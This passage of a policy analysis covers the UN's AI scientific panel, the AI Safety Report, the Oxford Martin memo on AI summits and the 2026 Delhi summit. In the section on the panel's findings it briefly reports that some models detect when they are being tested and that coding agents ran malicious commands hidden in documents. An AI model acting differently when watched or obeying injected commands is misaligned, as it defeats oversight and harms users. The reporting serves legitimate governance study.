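The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report. It also limited both the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI. The panel therefore does not address autonomous weapons, and it treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate when the military is involved. It cannot cover much of what American and Chinese experts discuss in their unofficial talks.

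Governments influence the panel mainly when its members are selected. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes 40 candidates, giving "due consideration" to those whom states have nominated. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

That last step is usually a formality, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

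Ukraine supported having a panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue.

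The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took their seats despite their government's vote. The panel also has two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang.

### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) about three months later, after one plenary meeting in person and more than 60 online. A fuller version is to follow in 2027.

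Its central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Safety testing has not kept up. Companies design most of the tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

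AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, make this worse. Agents already sometimes violate instructions, and the panel found no scientific guarantee that they won't. They are also easy to attack. In one study, attackers hid malicious commands in documents that coding agents read, and the agents ran the commands in up to 84% of attempts.

A second group of findings concerns who controls the technology. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Citing UN trade officials, the panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Even most rich governments lack the technical staff to understand what is changing. This is perhaps the most relevant finding for diplomacy, because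 a state that cannot check a claim about a model has to rely on someone else's assessment, often a company's.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

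The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it sometimes comes close. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the arrival of AI agents "demands action". It also says that a Global Fund on AI, which the UN Secretary-General proposed, may help poorer countries. A government that already distrusts the UN could object to these statements.

### Reception in Geneva

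The panel presented its findings on 6–7 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue, which was also open to companies, academics and campaigners. According to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, Secretary-General António Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. In its statement, the EU stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

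Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Later in the month of the Dialogue, Brookings and a European think tank held a private discussion of the summer's summits. Several participants took a "glass-half-full" view of Geneva because they thought the panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York in 2027, although the panel's members have three-year terms.

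Critics objected to the same emphasis on safety. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more attention than the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want to know how the panel ranked its topics. Dignum, one of the five critics, had served on the UN advisory group that proposed the panel, so the criticism is not opposition to having a panel.

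Their other objections are about method:

- The mandate asks for disagreements as well as consensus, but the report offers a "broad consensus" and adds only that members need not endorse every point.
- It warns against companies testing their own products, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.
- It names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of interest by individual members.

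The first two are the most serious. Forty people from different fields and regions must have disagreed about something in three months, and a minister would learn more from knowing what they disagreed about. The reliance on developers' evidence is harder to avoid, because often nobody else has access to the models, but the panel could at least have marked which findings depended on that evidence.

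### Should governments approve the wording?

Both sides of the argument about independence cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its long assessments and remain responsible for the evidence in them. Most politicians read only the summary for policymakers, and governments approve it line by line. Governments also help decide which questions the scientists answer, and all member states together set the rules of procedure. The UN's biodiversity panel (IPBES) works in a similar way.

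Neither AI assessment gives states the power to approve its text line by line. Tucker and colleagues regard such approval as the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence, and say it is unclear whether the AI panel's reports will go through similar filtering. They are probably too suspicious, because Resolution 79/325 contains no approval step and the panel states that it had full discretion over its first report. The General Assembly can hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, so states can raise objections but cannot edit the reports.

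The resolution leaves out government approval because states could not agree on what role governments should have. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more involvement in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The compromise was a vague text that left the panel to write its own rules.

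The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a middle course, in which a committee of experts would draft the annual report. A separate AI Advisory Council could then add dissenting footnotes and change the language to encourage political support. Each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. The council would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

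The resolution has no such council, so the UN did not adopt the most distinctive part of the Oxford plan. Some of the rest resembles what the UN adopted, but this is little evidence that Oxford influenced the resolution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted the annual report to coincide with the Global Dialogue, and the resolution has the panel present it there. But the initiative's submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), notes that the UN's first draft already asked the panel to present its findings to the Dialogue. Like the January draft in the hypothetical case of the summit communiqué, this earlier draft rules Oxford out as the source.

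The best reason to let governments approve the text of a scientific assessment is that they find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have accepted. Their diplomats can then quote it to each other without debating the science again. A panel with no ties to governments may also answer questions that no ministry is asking. Oweke thinks that assessment panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority when they neglect either.

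Speed is a strong argument on the other side. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and an IPBES assessment about three. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow at least a thousandfold during a six-year cycle. Drafting and review take up much of those years, and government approval only part of them, but Oweke notes that the IPCC's approval process has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

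Governments' self-interest could damage a scientific assessment of AI more than one of climate. The United States and China have 90% of the largest computing clusters, and their companies build almost all of the leading models. If every government had to agree to every line, either country could strike out an unwelcome finding about its own industry. Oxford's two-thirds rule would prevent this, though a government that lost the vote could still disown the report. The rule would also let a two-thirds majority rewrite a finding that the scientists believed to be correct.

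For an annual report, the footnotes in the Bletchley rules seem the better option. A government can object without delaying everybody else, and readers can see who objected and to what. Footnotes would not satisfy governments that want a real say in the text, but they would give the UN panel a simple way to show disagreement, including among its own members, which is what its critics have asked for.

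Pressure on the panel could also come from technology companies or the UN itself. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel also depends on the UN for staff. According to Oweke, states did not want to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, but that office now coordinates it. The people who helped edit the report came from the United Nations University and answered to the panel on matters of substance, which offers some protection.

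### Where the assessments have had an effect

Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister. Each related the report to his own government's priorities. Narayan wrote about growth and prosperity. Vaishnaw, whose country was about to host the New Delhi summit, connected safety with inclusion and with fair access to computing power and data, neither of which is the report's main subject.

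The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) is a web page that summarises the findings and names the Australian adviser. The page is weak evidence of uptake, because advisory panel members are expected to promote the report at home.

According to the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, the public reporting provisions of SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI safety, cover four categories of risk and draw on the International AI Safety Report and a report that California commissioned itself. If so, the international report has helped to shape binding rules in the state where several of the biggest AI companies are based, even though the federal government no longer takes part in the assessment. It is difficult to say how much the international report added, since California's own experts could have read the same research.

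The other case is China. The Safety Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and participants said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. The idea could plausibly have reached China through Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is China's nominee on the advisory panel, or through Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, who are among the senior advisers. But the summary does not name the law or the speakers, who spoke under a rule of anonymity. The report could not be the source if Chinese drafts used the same three categories before the interim report of May 2024. If the categories appeared only afterwards, the report would be a likely source, though borrowing a list of risks does not show that Beijing accepted any rule it would otherwise have refused.

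The UN has treated the Safety Report inconsistently. Resolution 79/325 does not mention it. When the panel published its assessment in July, the United Nations (2026) issued a press release calling it "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, although Bengio's team had been publishing on the risks for two years. But the panel's scientists cite the Safety Report several times, including on how far safety depends on companies' goodwill.

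The UN panel also adopted one of the Safety Report's main ideas, along with its name, the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. The idea probably came through Bengio, who led both projects. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report, is also on the UN panel, as are two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf.

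Participants in the July discussion thought that international forums were converging on the same set of risks, partly because of these two reports. They may well be right, but a diplomat who reads the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent opinions.

### The American position

The United States quietly stopped supporting the Safety Report. In July 2025, six months into President Trump's second term, the British list of national nominees still named a lawyer from the US Commerce Department as the American adviser. That entry may have been out of date. The list seems not to have been checked closely, since it gives South Korea's nominee the same job title as Nigeria's. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the new edition.

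American researchers stayed involved after the federal government left. The 2026 report's writers and advisers include people from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and American companies reviewed the text. The report therefore lost little expertise, but it no longer has an official audience in the country that has most of the relevant companies.

The United States objected much more forcefully to the UN panel, but it did so late. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the August 2025 meeting that created the panel, the United States called for a vote on a different resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. It let the AI resolution pass without a vote. Six months later, its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of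 the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. In Geneva in July 2026, a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level", so the United States had not withdrawn entirely.

This history fits the realist account of expert influence fairly well. The United States helped to launch the Safety Report under President Biden and stopped supporting it under a president with different priorities, while the evidence of risk was, according to the report, growing. The administration made its decision before the 2026 edition came out, but the interim and first full reports had been available for a year or more.

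A right to approve the text would probably not have kept the United States in the UN panel. The American delegate objected that the UN should not be dealing with the subject. The panel had yet to meet, so there were no findings to dispute. The United States also left the forum that Britain and the other Bletchley countries had offered it outside the UN, even though that forum's report made no recommendations and allowed anyone who disagreed to say so in a footnote.

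## The Oxford Martin memo on how to run the AI summits

No permanent institution runs the Safety Report or the summits that receive it. Each summit's host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. In January 2025 researchers at AIGI and elsewhere wrote a memo proposing more lasting arrangements, and in July 2026 some of them reviewed how much of what they proposed had happened. Because they had specified what they wanted and by when, their influence is easier to check than GovAI's was at Bletchley.

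### AIGI and its claims

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is part of the Oxford Martin School, which brings together researchers from across the university to work on global problems. Robert Trager, the political scientist who led the certification plan for civilian AI, runs it with Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist. The earliest papers in *International AI Governance*, a list of AIGI's publications, date from July 2023. AIGI already existed at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Trager praised the summit as AIGI's director in comments for the University of Oxford.

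Unlike GovAI, AIGI is still part of Oxford, but the two share people. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes Trager as GovAI's international governance lead as well as AIGI's co-director. (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for digital technology.)

In *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the Oxford Martin School calls AIGI's research "agenda-setting" for debates at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States. It cites affiliates in senior posts at the EU's AI Office and the British safety institute as evidence that AIGI turns research into regulation. It also says that AIGI was helping to set the agenda for the 2026 summit through an official preparatory event in New Delhi. These posts and the event show that AIGI has access to policymakers, but not that they adopted its advice. The school published the piece on 30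 January 2026, before there was a summit declaration to compare with that advice.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) does have access to summits, officials and AI companies. In May 2024 Trager spoke on two panels at the Seoul summit, according to AIGI's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). He wanted AI developers and the owners of large data centres to report internationally, so that a company could not avoid notice by splitting a model's training between countries. Later that month he moderated a day-long event on AI governance in Geneva that AIGI had helped the ITU plan. The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* describes workshops in Geneva the following year with officials from France, Japan and Singapore and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another workshop in Shanghai.

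### Thirty authors and a workshop

The memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), has thirty authors. Trager, Lucia Velasco, Charles Martinet and Henry de Zoete did the most to shape it. Velasco had advised several Spanish ministers and prime ministers, and Martinet came from a French AI safety centre. De Zoete knew from experience what a summit host has to improvise, because he had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and been one of its two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit.

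The other authors include Yoshua Bengio, three GovAI researchers, analysts at an American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, and two employees of Google DeepMind. Three work at Chinese institutes: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Lu Chuanying, who works on cyberspace policy in Shanghai. Two more work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. The authors list their employers but do not say who paid for the work.

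Although the memo has many authors from rival countries, it states that authorship "does not imply agreement with every recommendation". Xue's name therefore does not show that Tsinghua supported every part of the plan, let alone that Beijing did.

AIGI also held a workshop for the memo, attended by representatives of earlier summits' organisers. This gave the authors access to officials with practical knowledge, but it makes the memo's influence harder to trace. If a later host did something the memo recommends, the idea may have come to Oxford from those officials.

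Velasco and colleagues published the memo online on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. That was too late to change much in Paris, so the advice was in effect for the hosts of later summits.

### What the memo recommended

The authors wanted the summits to concentrate on "advanced AI", by which they meant systems, general-purpose or specialised, at least as capable as the most powerful ones of the day. No other international forum dealt specifically with these systems, they argued. They considered three possible agendas:

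- the risks of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley;
- its risks and its benefits, as in Seoul;
- AI in general, as planned for Paris, where subjects such as culture and the future of work had their own tracks.

They preferred the second. The broadest agenda would involve many more technology companies and could draw the summits into disputes over issues such as social media.

The authors proposed dividing summit participants into two tiers so that they could discuss risks and benefits without holding one enormous negotiation. In the top tier, "Track 1", states with strong AI industries would negotiate over advanced AI, with the leading companies as participants or observers. In "Track 2", a wider group of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The names are confusing because they usually distinguish official from unofficial diplomacy, whereas both tiers would be part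 of the same government summit.

The remaining recommendations concern how to keep the series going from one host to the next.

The first two summits were six months apart, which is hard on a host with no permanent staff to help. The Oxford Martin memo suggested one summit a year, with a smaller meeting in between where ministers and technical experts from the top tier would check progress on earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare for the next summit.

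The memo proposes a small core team that would stay for several summits and work with people the host appoints. This falls between the G7, whose small team changes with each presidency, and the UN, which has permanent staff. A full secretariat would need money and long negotiations, and its location could cause mistrust. For instance, an office at the OECD might look partisan because China is not a member.

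Hosting would rotate between regions. Top-tier countries in the next region would bid to host, and the top tier would choose the winner two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a troika.

Under the memo's proposal, a committee of top-tier states would keep a multi-year plan and set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host would set the agenda for the second tier. The host would also have "final authority" over what its summit produced, so it is unclear who would win if the host and the committee disagreed.

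Under the memo's proposals, the summit organisers would align their calendar with the UN's, share information with the UN, and draw on the technical work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

The memo also included a timetable. Within six months, governments were to name the next three hosts and start setting up the secretariat. Within a year, they were to settle the rules on participation and the procedures for handovers between hosts, and begin regular contact with the UN.

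### The position eighteen months later

On 15 July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published a review under the memo's title, with *One Year Later* added. They welcomed the wider attendance at Paris and New Delhi and the announcement of hosts up to 2028, but noted that the series still relied on informal rules, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They again argued for the two tiers, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, proposals that cover most of the original memo.

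| Recommendation | Position in July 2026 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on advanced AI | New Delhi put adoption and development first | The host's priorities, with American hostility to the safety agenda |
| One summit a year | A year from Paris to New Delhi, then 16 months to Geneva | The pace had slowed before the memo came out |
| Technical meetings in between | Still only a proposal | Nobody had the job of calling them |
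| A small lasting secretariat | None | American opposition to formal bodies; no one with authority to create it |
| Two tiers of participants | Not adopted | Hosts wanted wide attendance |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead | Geneva and the UAE announced in February 2026, with no open selection process | Volunteers with their own reasons |
| Three hosts coordinate | Switzerland prepared with India and expected to work with the UAE | Successive hosts had worked together since Seoul |
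| Regular links with the UN | Swiss organisers wanted to avoid duplicating the UN's Dialogue | The UN had created a forum on the same subject |

The closest matches concern the hosts. On 25 June 2025, less than five months after the memo came out, the Swiss government said it intended to host a summit in 2027 and told two ministries to start preparing, in collaboration with India. The announcement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), came almost exactly two years before the date eventually set for the Geneva summit. This is what one would expect if the Swiss had followed the memo.

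It is also what we would expect if Switzerland wanted a summit for its own reasons. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) says the country hoped to present itself as a centre of research and innovation. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told leaders in New Delhi that Geneva was "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo, 2026). Geneva has long competed for international meetings and had little need for Oxford to suggest this one.

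The selection did not follow the memo's procedure either. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, only sixteen months before the Geneva one. The UAE's position was less settled than the announcement suggested, since Swiss officials still described it in May 2026, along with Japan, as interested in hosting a future summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Switzerland is also missing from the memo's provisional list of top-tier members, the only countries that would have been allowed to host, so Geneva could not have bid if governments had adopted the plan with that list.

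Successive hosts were already coordinating before the memo. Britain helped South Korea organise the Seoul summit, and India co-chaired the Paris one. The memo may have helped make this practice look like a rule.

The link with the UN also has an earlier cause. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which the memo cites, governments promised a dialogue on AI governance. Once that dialogue existed, any summit organiser had to avoid competing with it. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that a Swiss minister used the dialogue's first session, in July 2026, to announce the dates of the Geneva summit. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. This timing suits delegates who want to continue an argument from one meeting to the other, though nothing public suggests that the organisers coordinated the dates.

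### Why the larger changes did not happen

The memo came out at a bad moment, a week before Vice-President JD Vance announced in Paris that he was "not here to talk about AI safety". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the United States had insisted the joint statement leave out existential risk, the environment and the UN. The United States then refused to sign the statement anyway. Regular contact with the UN, one of the subjects it had wanted left out, was among the memo's six recommendations.

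A year later Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told an audience in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as ThePrint reported. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the United States suggested by endorsing the New Delhi declaration that it might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal structures. Even a secretariat of five people who keep records is a formal structure, and it would have needed the consent of the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

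American opposition is only part of the explanation. The United States voted against the UN panel and criticised the Global Dialogue, yet the Dialogue has a secretariat, which the UN formed from the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office (United Nations, 2026). The General Assembly could create a forum by resolution, and the UN could then assign existing staff to it. The summits have no assembly or staff. The memo was addressed to "decision-makers", but no body could adopt it, and each host that accepted the plan would have given up some control over its own summit. The memo partly acknowledged this, identifying sustained political will, more than the choice of design, as the main difficulty.

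Hosts have kept that control. In August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced that the cabinet had settled the summit's direction and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out. Under the memo's plan, a committee of leading AI states would have set the summit's agenda for advanced AI.

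Outsiders have taken over a little of the work intended for the secretariat. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, promised to track progress on commitments from past and future summits. A non-profit can publish a list of commitments governments have broken, but it can't summon ministers to explain them.

The memo's best remaining chance of influencing the summits is probably in Geneva. At the online workshop that the Global Network Initiative described, Swiss organisers said they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums. By then, many people were asking for the same thing. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (March 2026), Hickok, Mohan and colleagues also criticised the lack of a secretariat and of any clear way to choose hosts. If Switzerland creates a small permanent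 office, one would need the planning papers to know whose advice it followed.

The ITU's 2025 governance report notes "recommendations to further institutionalize the series", which is more or less the memo's thesis. This is better evidence of AIGI's close relationship with the ITU than of an idea spreading on its merits, because the same report thanks Trager and his team for their "invaluable" help with the ITU's governance meeting, and AIGI includes the report in its own list of publications.

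The memo clearly passes the first step of the three-step test, since former organisers helped to inform it and one of its main authors had negotiated for a government. Uptake is unproven, because the recommendations that came closest to happening can all be explained well without it. No state is known to have changed its position because of the memo, and the most powerful state moved further from the memo's recommendations.

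The group behind the proposal also became narrower. The 2026 review has fourteen authors, and none of the five from Chinese institutes and Concordia AI is among them. They may simply have been busy, or the review may have needed fewer people. But a plan that depends on China and the United States sitting in the same small group loses something when its Chinese co-authors are absent from the second version. (AIGI's separate research on what the two countries could discuss continued.)

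### Who should sit in the top tier?

The memo's provisional top tier has sixteen members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. No African or Latin American country is in it. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part in the Bletchley summit, but would have moved to the second tier under this plan.

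Velasco and colleagues anticipate the usual complaint about exclusive groups, that "a small club of rich countries" makes decisions for everyone else. They reply that small groups reach agreements more easily than large ones, which tend to produce diluted texts. Poorer countries already have a voice in universal bodies such as the UN, they say, so a smaller forum for advanced AI would add to those bodies without replacing them. They also argue that the second tier would let other countries contribute, and that regular reviews of the entry criteria would give those countries a chance to move up to the first.

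The second argument is the most persuasive. A government excluded from one forum has less to complain about if it can participate fully in another that covers the same subject, and the UN's Dialogue has offered this since July 2026. But the Dialogue has no power to bind the companies that build the models, and those companies would be at the forum that excludes the government.

The memo would also have states in the top tier deal with the dangers of advanced AI while the rest discuss its opportunities. But a country with no AI industry could suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that a foreign model had made possible. Kenya has much the same interest as Spain in preventing that, and arguably fewer means of protecting itself. The argument for a small group is that it can reach agreement quickly, which does not explain why the states outside it should discuss only the opportunities.

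The memo's suggested entry criteria (AI capability, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation) don't settle who belongs either. Judged on computing power alone, the top tier would include only the United States and China. A list of sixteen is already a political compromise, so adding a few rotating seats for Africa and Latin America would not break a strict rule, and it would make the group only slightly larger.

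Company participation is another problem. The memo recommended including leading AI laboratories in the top tier because they would have to carry out much of what states agreed. That is reasonable, but it would admit Google DeepMind to meetings closed to most governments. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind, and although they disclosed this, a Nigerian diplomat might still find the arrangement hard to accept.

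Hickok and colleagues, who work for a digital rights coalition and an Indian law university, do not discuss the memo, but they describe how little influence a place in an outer tier can bring. The New Delhi summit was open to the public and gave campaigners and academics many sessions of their own. Those sessions had little connection with the decisions, and organisers kept civil society groups out on the day the prime minister spoke. Hickok and colleagues use the term "participation paradox" for this combination of more invitations to speak and almost no say over the agenda. They propose something close to the opposite of the memo's remedy, "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and campaigners would deliberate together.

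That would make the summits fairer, though probably slower, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China negotiating over their most capable systems in such a setting. Small meetings on advanced AI will happen whether or not the summits provide them. Tanner and colleagues describe how G7 leaders met with AI executives in June 2026, without China, in a format much like the memo's top tier.

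## University centres at the 2026 Delhi summit

India gave university researchers a more formal role in its summit than Britain had. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology recognised some of their meetings as official preparatory events, and a professor chaired one of the summit's seven working groups. The results of their work are also easier to check, because a draft of the summit declaration from nine days before the leaders met is public.

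### The closed meeting in New Delhi

AIGI held its event more than four months before the summit, with the think tanks Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported that the guests included Ajay Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, and Amit Shukla of the foreign ministry. Abhishek Singh, the head of IndiaAI, the government programme that organised the summit, also attended, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and staff from the British safety institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. During the same visit, Robert Trager and Henry de Zoete had separate meetings with Sood, Singh and Shukla, and dinners with members of parliament.

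The first panel discussed how to balance fast innovation with safety and accountability. Participants wanted global institutions that reflect the needs of emerging economies and raised problems that Western researchers often overlook, such as caste bias. A second panel covered local uses of AI in health and agriculture. Speakers on a third panel, about jobs, called for retraining and social protection. In a keynote, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind warned that AI that speeds up scientific discovery can also speed up its misuse.

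AIGI promised that the findings would feed into the deliberations on the summit's outputs. Its account describes broad themes but no proposed wording, so any influence on the final text is hard to trace. Two of the panels also shared their subjects, and part of their names, with the summit's working groups. AIGI was probably following the host's agenda here, so the later appearance of retraining in the declaration is weak evidence of AIGI's influence.

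### Seven events on four continents

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), part of National Law University Delhi, sought advice from much farther away, holding events with the digital rights coalition Global Network Initiative (GNI) in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi, Geneva and twice in Barcelona between June and December 2025. The Indian government accredited four of these events, according to GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. CCG and GNI also helped about fifty campaigners and academics, mostly from poorer countries, travel to Delhi for the summit.

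Mago and Tewari, in *Insights Document*, collected what participants had asked for. They did not want governments to ignore long-term risks, but they wanted at least as much attention for harms that are already happening. Their requests were often quite concrete:

- databases of AI incidents, so that the right company or agency can be held accountable;
- fair pay and social protection for the gig workers who label training data;
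- investment in neglected languages;
- electricity and internet connections as well as access to models;
- a role for affected communities before a system is in use.

The Centre for Communication Governance's *Insights Document* page presented these findings as material for a convention on 17 February and for discussions at the summit. More than 400 people attended the convention, and the centre's *Reinforcements & Learning* lists government representatives from India, Brazil, France and Germany among them.

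The convention came too late to influence the declaration's text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, and the final version differs from it only in small language corrections. The seven earlier events could still have contributed, as could CCG's contacts with the Indian government, which began in March 2025.

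### A professor in the chair

The best-placed academic was Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in Chennai. He chaired the working group on Safe and Trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He had also led the committee that wrote India's AI governance guidelines, and he attended AIGI's closed meeting. CeRAI was one of the summit's official "knowledge partners", according to DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit*.

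In December 2025, CeRAI hosted a two-day conference in Chennai. The programme from the Press Information Bureau (2025) included a closed session of the working group on the second day. The main idea under discussion was an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of tests, datasets and good practice for countries that cannot build their own. Mohammad Safirulla, a ministry official, said the group's discussions would contribute directly to outcomes for the leaders' declaration (IIT Madras, 2025).

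The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) recognises a "voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons" and a guidance note from the same working group. This is clearer evidence of uptake than GovAI had at Bletchley or AIGI had for its memo.

However, the library's name no longer included the word "safety", and the working group's title, "Safe and Trusted AI", had become "Secure and Trusted AI" at the head of the relevant passage. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in Delhi's. The wording changed before 10 February, but the draft does not show who asked for the change. American pressure is a plausible explanation, since Washington had removed "safety" from the name of its own safety institute in June 2025.

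Ravindran explains in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) that governments also did not commit enough funds for the commons to develop its own tests. For now, it will collect other people's work. The guidance note lists issues that a national AI policy should address, without recommending how. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, and Ravindran thinks almost none of them would have done so if it had been prescriptive.

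It is debatable how much of this was a university influencing a government. Ravindran says that he and his co-chairs agreed from the first day that regulation should not hold back the spread of AI, which was also India's position. The guidance note includes principles taken from the Indian guidelines. A ministry that chooses the person who wrote its own guidelines to chair an international group can expect a result it likes, as realists would predict. Ravindran and his colleagues may well have decided what the commons should contain, a question on which a ministry needs technical help, but there is no sign that they changed what India wanted from the summit.

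### What reached the final texts

The summit produced two documents: the governments' declaration and the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which thirteen companies signed. The table compares both with the proposals from the three centres' events.

| Result | Proposal | What the summit produced |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Shared tests and tools for safe AI (CeRAI) | The Trusted AI Commons |
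| Included | Retraining for workers (AIGI) | Voluntary principles and a playbook |
| Included by companies only | AI that works in neglected languages (CCG) | A promise of better testing |
| Weaker | Connectivity, infrastructure and local capacity (CCG) | A statement of their importance and a voluntary charter on access |
| Weaker | Continuous risk management by developers (CCG) | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" |
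| Weaker | Inclusive global governance (AIGI) | Cooperation "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Weaker | A real say for civil society (CCG) | General support for a "multistakeholder approach" |
| Missing | Incident databases and accountability for harm (CCG) | Nothing |
| Missing | Fair pay for data labellers (CCG) | Nothing |
| Missing | Social protection for workers (AIGI) | Nothing |
| Missing | Action on caste bias (AIGI) | Nothing |

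Proposals did well if India could present them as development and nobody was required to fund or follow them. Those that would have created a duty for a company or an employer were dropped. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "rights".

Governments at the Delhi summit set aside the fears about human survival that the AI Now Institute had criticised as a distraction, but they did not address the harms AI is already causing.

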